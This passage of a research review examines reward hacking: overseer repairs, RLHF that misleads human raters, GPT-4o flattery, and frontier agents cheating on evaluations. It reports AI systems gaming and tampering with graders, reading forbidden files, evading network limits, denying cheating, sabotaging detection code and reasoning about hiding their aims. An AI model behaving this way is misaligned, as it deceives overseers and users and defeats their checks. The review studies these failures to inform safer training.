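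The medical gains could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues ran nearly every setting once, but they ran ordinary 50% dropout twice for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The average scores were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only one of the two runs showed a gain. The largest reported advantage of grouped dropout, 2.8 points, comes from comparing it with the lower of these two runs. The science results are more convincing, because both dropout rates improved the average at all three model sizes.

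### Returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint

A repair to the overseer may come too late if the policy has already learned bad behaviour from the old version. Gleave proposed returning the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each overseer update and retraining it from there.

Returning to the starting model after each overseer update requires extra training. Suppose developers want 500 steps of training and update the overseer after every 100. Continuing with the same policy takes 500 steps in total, while returning to the starting model after each update and training up to the next one takes 100 + 200 + 300 + 400 + 500, or 1,500 steps. Going back only to the start of the hacking would take fewer steps, but developers would need to know when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues' log-searching agent could help them find out.

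Bukharin and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing the idea, because each policy starts from the original model after the reward model is repaired. But the corrections came from a separate attack policy, not from ratings of the policy's own answers. The researchers also didn't continue training a hacked policy on the repaired reward model, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of starting again from the benefit of a better reward model. It therefore doesn't settle Gleave and Greenblatt's disagreement about whether rewarding a policy for exploits does lasting damage.

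Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, instead continue from a model that has already finished training. Their system searches for prompts that make the model write something harmful, and separately checks whether the reward model prefers a harmful answer to a safe one. They correct the reward model first and then use it to train the model further, arguing that the faulty reward model would otherwise keep reinforcing unsafe answers. They report that the procedure improved safety and preserved other abilities, which suggests that a model can benefit from a repaired reward model without being retrained from scratch. However, they targeted harmful answers, and habits learned by exploiting a reward model might be harder to remove.

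### Rewarding a policy for fooling its overseer

Ordinary training can make a repair look better than it is, because the policy may not find the remaining errors. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a harsher test, which trains the policy to get high scores from the overseer under test and low scores from a more accurate reference overseer. The policy receives its usual reward when the two overseers agree about an output, and more when the tested overseer gives the higher score.

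The experiment used a simplified version of the word game Codenames. The policy, based on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a clue. A fixed program guesses the words most similar to the clue and stops when it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words the program guesses before that. One of the flawed overseers ignores two of the bad words, so it overrates clues that would lead the program to them.

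The researchers also tried two ways of helping this overseer. In one, the policy lists the words its clue is aimed at, and the overseer judges whether the program would guess them all. In the other, a second model also learns to raise objections, each naming a bad word the program would guess before one of the listed words. The overseer then only has to check the objections.

| Help for the flawed overseer | True score, ordinary reward | True score, incentive to fool the overseer |
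|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Policy lists its target words | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Second model also raises objections | 2.95 | 2.87 |

With ordinary rewards, an overseer without help seemed about as good as one with a list of target words. The incentive exposed a large difference. The true score fell by 1.05 without help and by 0.35 with the list. Meanwhile, the unaided overseer's own score only dropped from 4.22 to 4.00, so a developer who saw just that number would have missed most of the damage. (The comparison between methods is rough, because they calculate rewards on different scales.)

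The game is unusually favourable to objections. As one reader of the study pointed out, the best objection always names the bad word closest to the clue, which is also the word that determines the true score. In a real debate, a false objection can be very persuasive. The objections also couldn't fix an overseer that misjudged the similarity between words. The test needs a reference overseer that is better than the one being tested, which developers may not have for tasks that people can't judge.

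### Whether a repair has held

Adv-RM comes closest to passing both kinds of test. New ordinary policies trained with its repaired reward models took longer to decline, and after two rounds a new attack policy could no longer exploit them. The attack policy resembles the one in the Codenames experiment but uses a second reward model instead of the reference overseer.

But every round used the same method of attack, so the repair might protect only against that method. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes image networks that learned to defeat the usual attacks during adversarial training but could still be fooled by examples made for other networks. It also cites a 2022 study in which language models remained exploitable after extensive adversarial training. The judge that Zhao and colleagues retrained on empty answers likewise rejected nearly all of the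 original strings but accepted some new ones. A stronger test of Adv-RM would use a different attack, such as Zhang and colleagues' search for gibberish, and run it until it succeeded or the budget ran out.

No one has shown that any of these repairs holds against a new policy that can search differently and without a time limit. Ordinary training is less demanding, and developers may gain more there by replacing a weak overseer than by repairing it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the policy trained with the stronger verifier stayed near its best HealthBench score, though its answers still got worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

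Adv-RM and rubric dropout both did much more to delay or reduce the decline in true quality than to raise its peak. For Adv-RM, this is roughly what the brittleness explanation predicts, since rare errors cause harm only after the policy starts to find them. Rubric dropout had a similar effect without correcting any of the judge's errors, so the amount of hacking also depends on how consistently training rewards an error. A developer who could measure true quality would gain little from either method, because stopping ordinary training at the peak would give a policy that is nearly as good. In practice developers can't measure it, so a slower decline helps by giving them more time to notice the problem.

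## Fresh human feedback as a correction, and when people are fooled

In reply to the brittleness argument, Greenblatt said that ordinary human ratings already repair the overseer, provided developers keep collecting them on the policy's latest answers. This works only if people see the answers that fooled the reward model before training has gone far wrong, and recognise them as bad. There is fairly good evidence that people can see these answers in time, but much weaker evidence that they can recognise them as bad.

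### The feedback loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues built such a loop for simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). The policy acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more reward from a reward model. Meanwhile, a person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair. The reward model trains on all the choices so far, and the policy continues training with the updated rewards.

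If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the reward model's predicted probability that the person will prefer the first is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

If the reward model's predicted rewards total 3 for the first clip and 1 for the second, it predicts an 88% chance that the person will prefer the first. If the person picks the second clip anyway, training lowers the predicted reward for whatever happened in the first. The correction is largest when the reward model was most confident in its wrong prediction, so the model changes a lot when a person rejects an exploit that it had scored very highly.

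The loop needs little human time. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. On eight standard robotics tasks, training on 700 choices worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 choices.

Christiano and colleagues also tested training without fresh feedback by collecting all the comparisons at the start. A program always picked the clip with the higher true reward, so incorrect labels couldn't explain any failure. The policies did poorly compared with those that got the same number of labels spread over training. In the game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and hit the ball back and forth endlessly.

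*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that a policy keeps exploring after the ratings stop. The reward model's estimates for situations that nobody has rated are then sometimes far too high. This supports Greenblatt's account, at least for games and simple robots, where a short clip usually shows whether the policy is doing well.

### Whether people see the exploit in time

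Raters in these experiments saw less than 1% of the policy's behaviour, but an exploit usually has to become common before it does much damage to average quality, and a common exploit will turn up in a small sample. Timing is the harder problem. FAR.AI warned in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that a policy might exploit the overseer faster than people can correct it.

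Suppose an exploit starts in one answer in 1,000, each training step raises its odds by 10%, and people rate 500 answers per batch. If they rate a batch after 20 steps, the exploit appears in about 0.7% of answers, and there is a 97% chance that at least one rater sees it. If they wait 100 steps, it appears in 93% of answers.

Christiano and colleagues collected labels less often as training went on, so that each doubling of training time added roughly the same number of labels. This schedule makes sense if the reward model becomes reliable early, but it would be a bad one if policies find errors faster as they become more capable.

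Their method of choosing clips could also hide some exploits. They trained three reward models, drew ten candidate pairs for every one they used, and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, so people are less likely to see an exploit that fools all three models. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

### A hand in front of the camera

Human feedback doesn't correct an exploit that looks like success to the raters. In OpenAI's 2017 post on the same research, *Learning from human preferences*, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects while raters watched through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

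The raters made the error because they had trouble judging depth from the camera angle. The reward model had correctly learned what they approved of, and a perfectly robust one would have given the same reward. More ratings from the same angle would have made the problem worse. OpenAI's researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

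Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same effect in language models. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train policies with about 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

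The reading policies trained against one of two reward models, one built from people's judgments of such arguments and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models. The programming overseer was a script that ran only the two simplest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose it because their raters mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves, and its verdicts agreed with raters' almost as well as raters agreed with each other.

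They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run the code. The raters' verdicts changed after training, although the policies' true accuracy barely did.

| Task and training overseer | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
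|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

In the first row, the raters ended up with an error rate above 50%, which is worse than chance. Since only about half of the reading answers were right, this means raters approved wrong answers more often than right ones. If developers had updated the reward model on these ratings, they would have trained it to score wrong answers higher than right ones.

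Raters put at least as much effort into judging the trained policies. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code and wrote slightly more tests for it. But on the reading task, the trained policies were better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for one answer. On the programming task, the trained policy's code often passed every test a rater wrote, although the policy had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. The code was also harder to read after training, so raters depended more on testing.

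As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies on the true answers. Accuracy rose, and raters' mistaken approvals increased much less than in the main experiment. Whether reinforcement learning makes a policy misleading therefore depends on what the overseer rewards.

### An overseer that never saw the story

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. In the reading task, the reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage, though the passages average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

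So the policy could rarely learn to answer correctly, and the overseer couldn't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup with the general reward model, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then supplied the full passage to both models, switched to a newer policy model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward. When they removed the passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so the missing passages can't be the whole reason for the decline in the original setup.

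Chandna and colleagues' replication is partial. They tested one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming policy, though they found that length limits cut off about a third of that policy's problem descriptions. The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real raters can't read everything. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions this.

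Wen and colleagues' finding that raters approved more of the trained policies' wrong answers still stands, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such policies. A reward model that isn't given the passage is also a poor example of adversarial brittleness, because it can't reliably judge even ordinary answers. The reading result is best taken as showing what happens when the overseer has no access to the truth and can only reward a convincing argument. That lack of access may be a bug in a reading experiment, but it could be unavoidable on tasks that nobody knows how to check.

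### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

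Changing the weights on the reward signals can be enough to make flattery raise the total reward. Suppose a flattering answer loses two points on the main signal and gains three from user ratings. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the answer loses half a point overall. With equal weights, it gains half a point.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results, and later called this the wrong decision.

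The user trial was a weak check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. A policy that has learned to win approval should do well in such a trial. The synthetic gold judges that shared their overseers' blind spots had the same weakness.

This was mostly a specification gap. A thumbs-up can accurately show that someone liked an answer, but OpenAI wanted more than that. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI's account of the causes is an early assessment and reports no training run without the new reward, so it is unknown how much that reward contributed.

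Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish this from standard training, which uses feedback from hired annotators. An annotator can follow a written standard and check facts, while a user can press a button for any reason. Still, satisfaction can be a poor guide to honesty in experiments too. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, the training also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and vague wording.

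### Mistakes that new ratings can correct

A reward model can give a high score to text that no person would accept, such as the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. One round of human ratings would expose this kind of error, and Greenblatt's argument works well for it.

People are more likely to be misled by plausible content, such as an invented statistic or a program that passes a few simple tests. A reward model trained on their choices can inherit these weaknesses in addition to its own. Wen and colleagues point out that fooling people is harder for the policy than fooling the reward model, because it receives only the reward model's scores and the tricks it learns from them must also work on people. When they do, new human ratings reinforce the error.

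Adding raters can make mistakes more likely, as voting can with LLM judges. If every wrong answer in the first reading setup were equally convincing and raters decided independently, a majority of five would approve a wrong answer 33% of the time before training and 76% of the time after it.

Scalable oversight might help, but as FAR.AI notes, it can't protect against an answer that fools both the person and the AI assistant.

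### Raters with more time and better tools

None of these studies shows that experts with enough time would be fooled. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit. People can evidently solve these problems if they read the passage properly, though these groups weren't judging a persuasive argument. The programming benchmark had an average of 34 tests per problem, while raters in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4. Wen and colleagues also disabled copying from the programming interface so that raters couldn't ask a chatbot.

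They acknowledge that they didn't compare raters of different abilities or try feedback more detailed than a verdict of right or wrong. One automated aid, a probe that reads a model's internal activations, was little better than chance at detecting flawed code from their policies, though it had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such code.

A stronger study would give the same outputs to raters with different amounts of time and different tools, then feed their ratings back into training for several rounds. If experts approved no more wrong answers in the last round than in the first, the online-correction reply would have much better support. If they approved more each time, extra time and tools would only have delayed the problem. Such a study would be expensive, since Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for a three-minute reading judgment, and half an hour at the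 same rate would cost up to $30 per answer.

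## Frontier models that exploit their graders, and what they learn from it

The policies that Wen and colleagues trained could only write an answer and receive a score. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, often work as *agents*, which run commands, open files and search the web, sometimes for hours. In most tests, a script then checks the result. An agent can discover its grader's weakness during a single task, for example by finding and reading the grading files.

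### Cheating that spoils the measurement

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models from several developers had got impossibly high scores on its tasks by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task setup. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, lists using cached answers and interfering with the evaluation timer among the methods. The models disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them, so they weren't confused about what METR wanted.

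By June 2026, METR had been unable to get a usable score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. METR gave it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The aim was to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts attempts that break the rules as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting those attempts as successes raised the estimate to over 270 hours. Leaving them out removed data from some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

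It doesn't take a huge amount of cheating to produce a gap that large. Suppose a model honestly completes 90% of one-hour tasks and 40% of 16-hour tasks, and passes another 35% of the 16-hour tasks by cheating. Its horizon is the task length at which a logistic (S-shaped) curve, fitted to the success rate against the logarithm of task length, crosses 50%. If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is about 10 hours. If it counts as success, the model passes 75% of the 16-hour tasks, which makes the curve much flatter and puts the horizon at 256 hours, far beyond the longest task.

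In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic had to find hidden strings, called flags, in simulated computer systems. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that each model tried to cheat in between 7.8% and 14.1% of its 475 runs. Some looked up answers online, got round network restrictions or probed the evaluation software. In one test that was unsolvable because AISI had set it up wrongly, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems.

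AISI found that stronger models did not cheat more often than weaker ones, and attributed differences in cheating rates mainly to how developers had trained the models. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time when asked. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) argues that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. The two claims are compatible because AISI compared how often the models cheated.

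Serious misbehaviour seems to be much rarer in ordinary work. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol redo real coding tasks from its employees and estimated that it did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 1 in 400 of them. Such actions include making up research results and uploading sensitive data without permission, so the estimate isn't a rate of reward hacking.

### Two measurements from late 2026

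*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026), a September study mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, deliberately gave agents opportunities to cheat. One task, part of a tournament based on visual clues, shows a photograph and asks where the photographer stood. The image's metadata contains the path to a file of reference coordinates. Agents are allowed to notice the path, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. Other tasks give agents access to a colleague's protein designs, a claimed proof of an open conjecture or a chess engine.

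In most tasks, an agent counts as cheating if it reads even the first lines of the forbidden material, whether or not it uses them or later admits it. The overall score is the average of ten categories. For nine of them, Phan and colleagues measure the share of attempts (or, for software repairs, tasks) that involve cheating. The tenth is sycophancy, measured by how far a user's stated belief or financial interest shifts the model's probability estimate. If a model gives an event a 40% chance but tells a user who expects it that the chance is 55%, it has moved 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

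The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December. It defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in objectives or evaluation criteria to get a favourable outcome without completing the intended task. According to its announcement, the five lowest rates ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%, all for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates for individual models over 25 scenarios.

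| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra (CheatBench), GPT-6.2 Astra (Gray Swan) | 47% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

The two tests used different versions of Astra, so part of that gap may be real improvement. For the other three models, CheatBench's rates are 7 to 27 points higher.

One possible reason is how clearly the tests state their rules. CheatBench often relies on context, such as a job interview, to imply that the agent should do its own work. Phan and colleagues chose this approach because an explicit ban would test whether the agent follows instructions, and would hint that someone was checking. Gray Swan's announcement doesn't specify how its tasks set out what is allowed, but if they use explicit rules, that would help explain its lower rates.

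Phan and colleagues measured how much an explicit instruction changes the rates by adding one sentence to their prompts.

| Model | No added sentence | Told not to cheat | Told to do its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 59% | 80% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37% | 17% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 3% | 4% |

With an explicit instruction, Astra's rate falls almost to zero while Gemini's stays above half, much as in Gray Swan's results. Reminders don't always help this much. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and found that seven frontier agents hacked in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid methods lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

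CheatBench also makes honest success impossible, or nearly impossible, in five of its ten categories. The photograph checker compares answers with random coordinates instead of the photograph's real location. The writing grader rates every original piece below the reference, and every valid drawing ranks sixth. An agent therefore keeps failing however well it works, which probably produces more cheating than a test where honest work can succeed.

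A single category can also have a large effect on the average. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated on 62% of the mathematical research tasks but averaged 5.6% across the other nine categories. The cheating rate also depends on the harness, the software surrounding the model. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's own harness and in 96.6% with a general-purpose one.

Rates can change quickly from one model to the next. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported CheatBench's first results on 22 September, before Opus 5.5 was included. The lowest rate was then 48.2%. Phan and colleagues caution that a low score only means an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

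Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But the leading AI companies are its clients, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. These ties are a reason for outsiders to replicate the low rates for OpenAI's models, though GPT-6 Astra's rates were also low in CheatBench's reminder experiment.

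*EvalSafetyGap* advises against pooling reward-hacking rates from different tests. It recommends that every report state what counts as one case, whether the agent could inspect the tests or scoring code, how many independent runs the researchers did, how they identified exploits, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

### Sorting the cases by cause

When an agent looks up an answer, it usually exploits a gap in the specification. In AISI's tests, an agent that finds the flag on a website submits the right string. A script that compares strings is correct to accept it, because the standard doesn't cover how the agent got the answer. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on cyberattack tasks, cites an audit of Cybench, a benchmark of such tasks. The audit found that in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%), the agent had searched for published solutions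 or overwritten the tests.

The classification is less clear when the instructions forbid the shortcut. One CheatBench task asks the agent to factor a large number without running code, but the verifier accepts the correct factors however the agent finds them. If the instructions are part of the standard, accepting factors from a program is an overseer error. If the standard is only that the factors are correct, the task has a specification gap. In either case, the grader needs to check how the agent worked, and a better comparison of numbers wouldn't help.

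CheatBench's jigsaw task contains a plain overseer error. The agent must count roughly 900 to 1,100 pieces by eye, and the checker is supposed to accept only the exact count. Instead, it rejects the true count and accepts a planted eight-digit number unrelated to the picture. The checker isn't brittle in the sense used for AI overseers, because it fails on ordinary answers too. The scoring bugs that METR reported in 2025 are also overseer errors if the code gave credit that METR's own rules disallowed.

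Tampering is easiest to recognise when an agent changes the tests. Researchers at UC Berkeley audited eight agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, their agent scored 100% by making the testing software report every test as passed. They built the agent to do this, so its score shows that the benchmark could be exploited but can't be used to estimate how often models tamper. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li et al., 2026), also from Berkeley, describes eight recurring flaws in such benchmarks and a system that uses coding agents to search for them.

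The Hugging Face incident is hard to classify. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* recounts that OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit real software vulnerabilities. In August 2026, METR judged that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Submitting stolen answers would have exploited a specification gap, and altering the scorer would have been tampering. Knowing how the scorer works could help an agent do either, or find an error in the scorer.

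Some undeserved passes may not be deliberate exploits. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify a work of art on a ranked list. The web page it fetched contained only an introduction, but the agent claimed to have verified that the work was number 17. The study treats this as probable fabrication but doesn't count it as reward hacking, because nothing showed that the claim targeted a weakness in the grading. A definition that only compares the score with the true quality would count it if the false claim earned credit, so rates from the two definitions aren't comparable.

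Beren Millidge attributed much of the Hugging Face incident to impossible tasks that the agents had no way to report. Phan and colleagues found some support for this when they replicated a chess test by Dean Valentine. The original prompt asked agents to show that they could beat the best chess algorithms, which no language model can do by its own play. When Phan and colleagues reworded that request to ask about playing against "other players", GPT-6 Astra's use of a forbidden chess engine fell from 90% of games to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's fell from 30% to zero, with 20 games per condition. The opponent was the same strong engine throughout, so the agents were responding to how the prompt described the goal, not to an easier game.

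### What these cases reveal about AI overseers

Nearly all of these graders are scripts, so their failures can't show that AI overseers are brittle. CheatBench's writing task uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as its reviewer. But the reviewer must declare a tie when a submission is nearly identical to the reference, so it is following its rule when it declares a tie for an agent that copied the reference.

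The cases are more informative about how agents find and use a grader's weaknesses. In ordinary training, an agent has to come across an exploit by chance, but an agent that can read the scoring code or submit many trial answers can search for one deliberately within a single attempt. An agent could do the same with an LLM judge if it could read the judge's instructions or query it freely.

Models sometimes cheat even when they know what the user wants. In CheatBench's protein task, the checker rejected seven of Claude Opus 5's designs. The model found a colleague's submission, wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy that work, and read it with its next command. Agents also cheated in 74.6% of attempts where they voiced a suspicion that their honesty was being tested, compared with 62.3% of the others.

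The development of recent models provides some direct evidence of AI overseers failing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training Beam, an open-weight language model, for conversation by using a reward model to compare its answers with another model's on nine qualities. In the first version, performance on a separate evaluation peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward model. The developers switched to stronger judges and better comparison answers, then fixed particular hacks. The reward model also preferred longer answers even though its criteria included avoiding filler, which looks like overseer error. The developers countered this preference by subtracting a penalty for length.

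The developers collected human ratings every two weeks on answers from the latest versions, with five people judging each pair. This is close to the correction Greenblatt had in mind. By the end, an automated judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. The agreement suggests that the final policy hadn't learned to exploit the judge with answers that human raters liked less, though such agreement can't reveal answers that mislead both the judge and the raters.

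*Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a specification gap in a script. Some tasks combined an ordinary request with a constraint that a program could check, such as a word limit. When the program alone supplied the reward, the model met the constraint but avoided doing what the user had asked. The developers then required a judge to confirm that the response addressed the request.

Rogero describes another overseer error, in which an OpenAI reward model favoured answers that mentioned creatures. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic rolled back a training run in which agents had learned to collect an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers. This was an overseer error if the honesty standard penalised needless disclaimers, but a specification gap if the standard didn't mention them. The problem with the user ratings that encouraged GPT-4o's flattery was mostly a specification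 gap.

AI judges are also an obvious remedy for scripts that check only the final result. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems with easy ways to cheat, such as editing the test files. It found that an LLM judge was very effective at detecting clear cases and that hidden tests added little. AISI uses an LLM monitor along with manual review. But training can also teach models to evade their monitors, as Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's developers, warned in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. How well an AI judge works therefore depends on how hard it is to fool.

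### Whether learning to cheat changes other behaviour

Greenblatt expected that temporarily rewarding a policy for exploiting a reward model would be mostly harmless, while Gleave thought it might do lasting damage. If the exploitation only lowers the quality of the work, developers can fix the grader and keep training. The damage is worse if the policy also learns to misbehave when no grader is involved.

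Anthropic published an experiment on this in November 2025. The researchers further trained a pretrained model on synthetic documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, such as ending the program early with a signal that the testing software would count as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training in which such tricks worked. To see whether cheating affected other behaviour, they ran six tests of misconduct and averaged the results.

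The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first training step in which more than 2% of attempts succeeded by cheating. From then on, misconduct rose on all six tests. It didn't rise in a comparison run where the researchers used the same coding tasks but discouraged hacking, so training on those tasks can't explain the increase by itself.

The model also misbehaved in ways that had little to do with passing tests and that its training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned in about half of its responses about hiding its real aims behind a harmless answer.

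Anthropic also tested ways to prevent the spread. After ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when working as an agent. More varied safety training worked better, as did stopping the model from hacking.

One remedy was *inoculation prompting*, in which the training instructions tell the model that hacking is acceptable. This one-line change reduced the final misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on more than 99% of the coding tasks. Rewarding the cheating was therefore not enough to cause most of the wider misconduct. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats against its instructions also becomes more likely to do other things it associates with dishonesty.

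That explanation might limit what the experiment implies for AI overseers. The graders were test scripts, and the model had read documents explaining how to cheat them. A policy that gets extra reward for a slightly longer answer may have no reason to associate the added length with cheating. Greenblatt could be right about grading errors of that kind even if deliberate test-rigging does lasting damage. However, Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues in which rewarding simpler forms of gaming led models to tamper with their rewards, so mild exploits aren't necessarily safe.

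Other experiments suggest that cheating can spread from one task to another. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained a model to imitate examples of minor hacks. Its rate of hacking then rose from 28% to 78% on tasks where hacking would cause serious harm. The tasks were synthetic, and imitation may teach a habit more directly than reinforcement learning does.

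Some models learn to hack more readily than others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After training on examples of hacking, GPT-OSS models hacked other coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. In reinforcement learning, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. A null result from a Qwen policy is therefore weak evidence about other models. Qwen policies are common in this field, and Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, trained one against their medical rubrics.

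A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that reinforcement learning can increase hacking even when researchers don't intend it to. DeepSeek-V3 exploited a set of tool-use tasks in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive evidence from a single model family.

In August 2026, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model in deliberately vulnerable environments, and the resulting agents attacked third-party systems in simulated evaluations to get higher rewards. The model misbehaved mainly where it could see a grader. In the 2025 experiment, by contrast, the model gained nothing by hiding its aims or sabotaging research.

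The model in Qi and colleagues' study resembles the agent Alex Turner warned about, which has learned to pursue its evaluation. Turner had argued that training on scores needn't produce such an agent. The result doesn't contradict him, because the researchers chose environments that rewarded exploiting the scoring, but it makes such an agent less hypothetical. Inoculation prompting might not help as much with this kind of model, because its misconduct seems to depend more on whether a reward is available than on whether it regards cheating as wrong.

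The pattern also makes testing harder. If a model misbehaves mainly when it can see a grader, a developer who tests it only in ordinary conversations may find nothing wrong. The developer would need to give it the same agentic tasks, with the same opportunities for harm, both with and without a visible grader.
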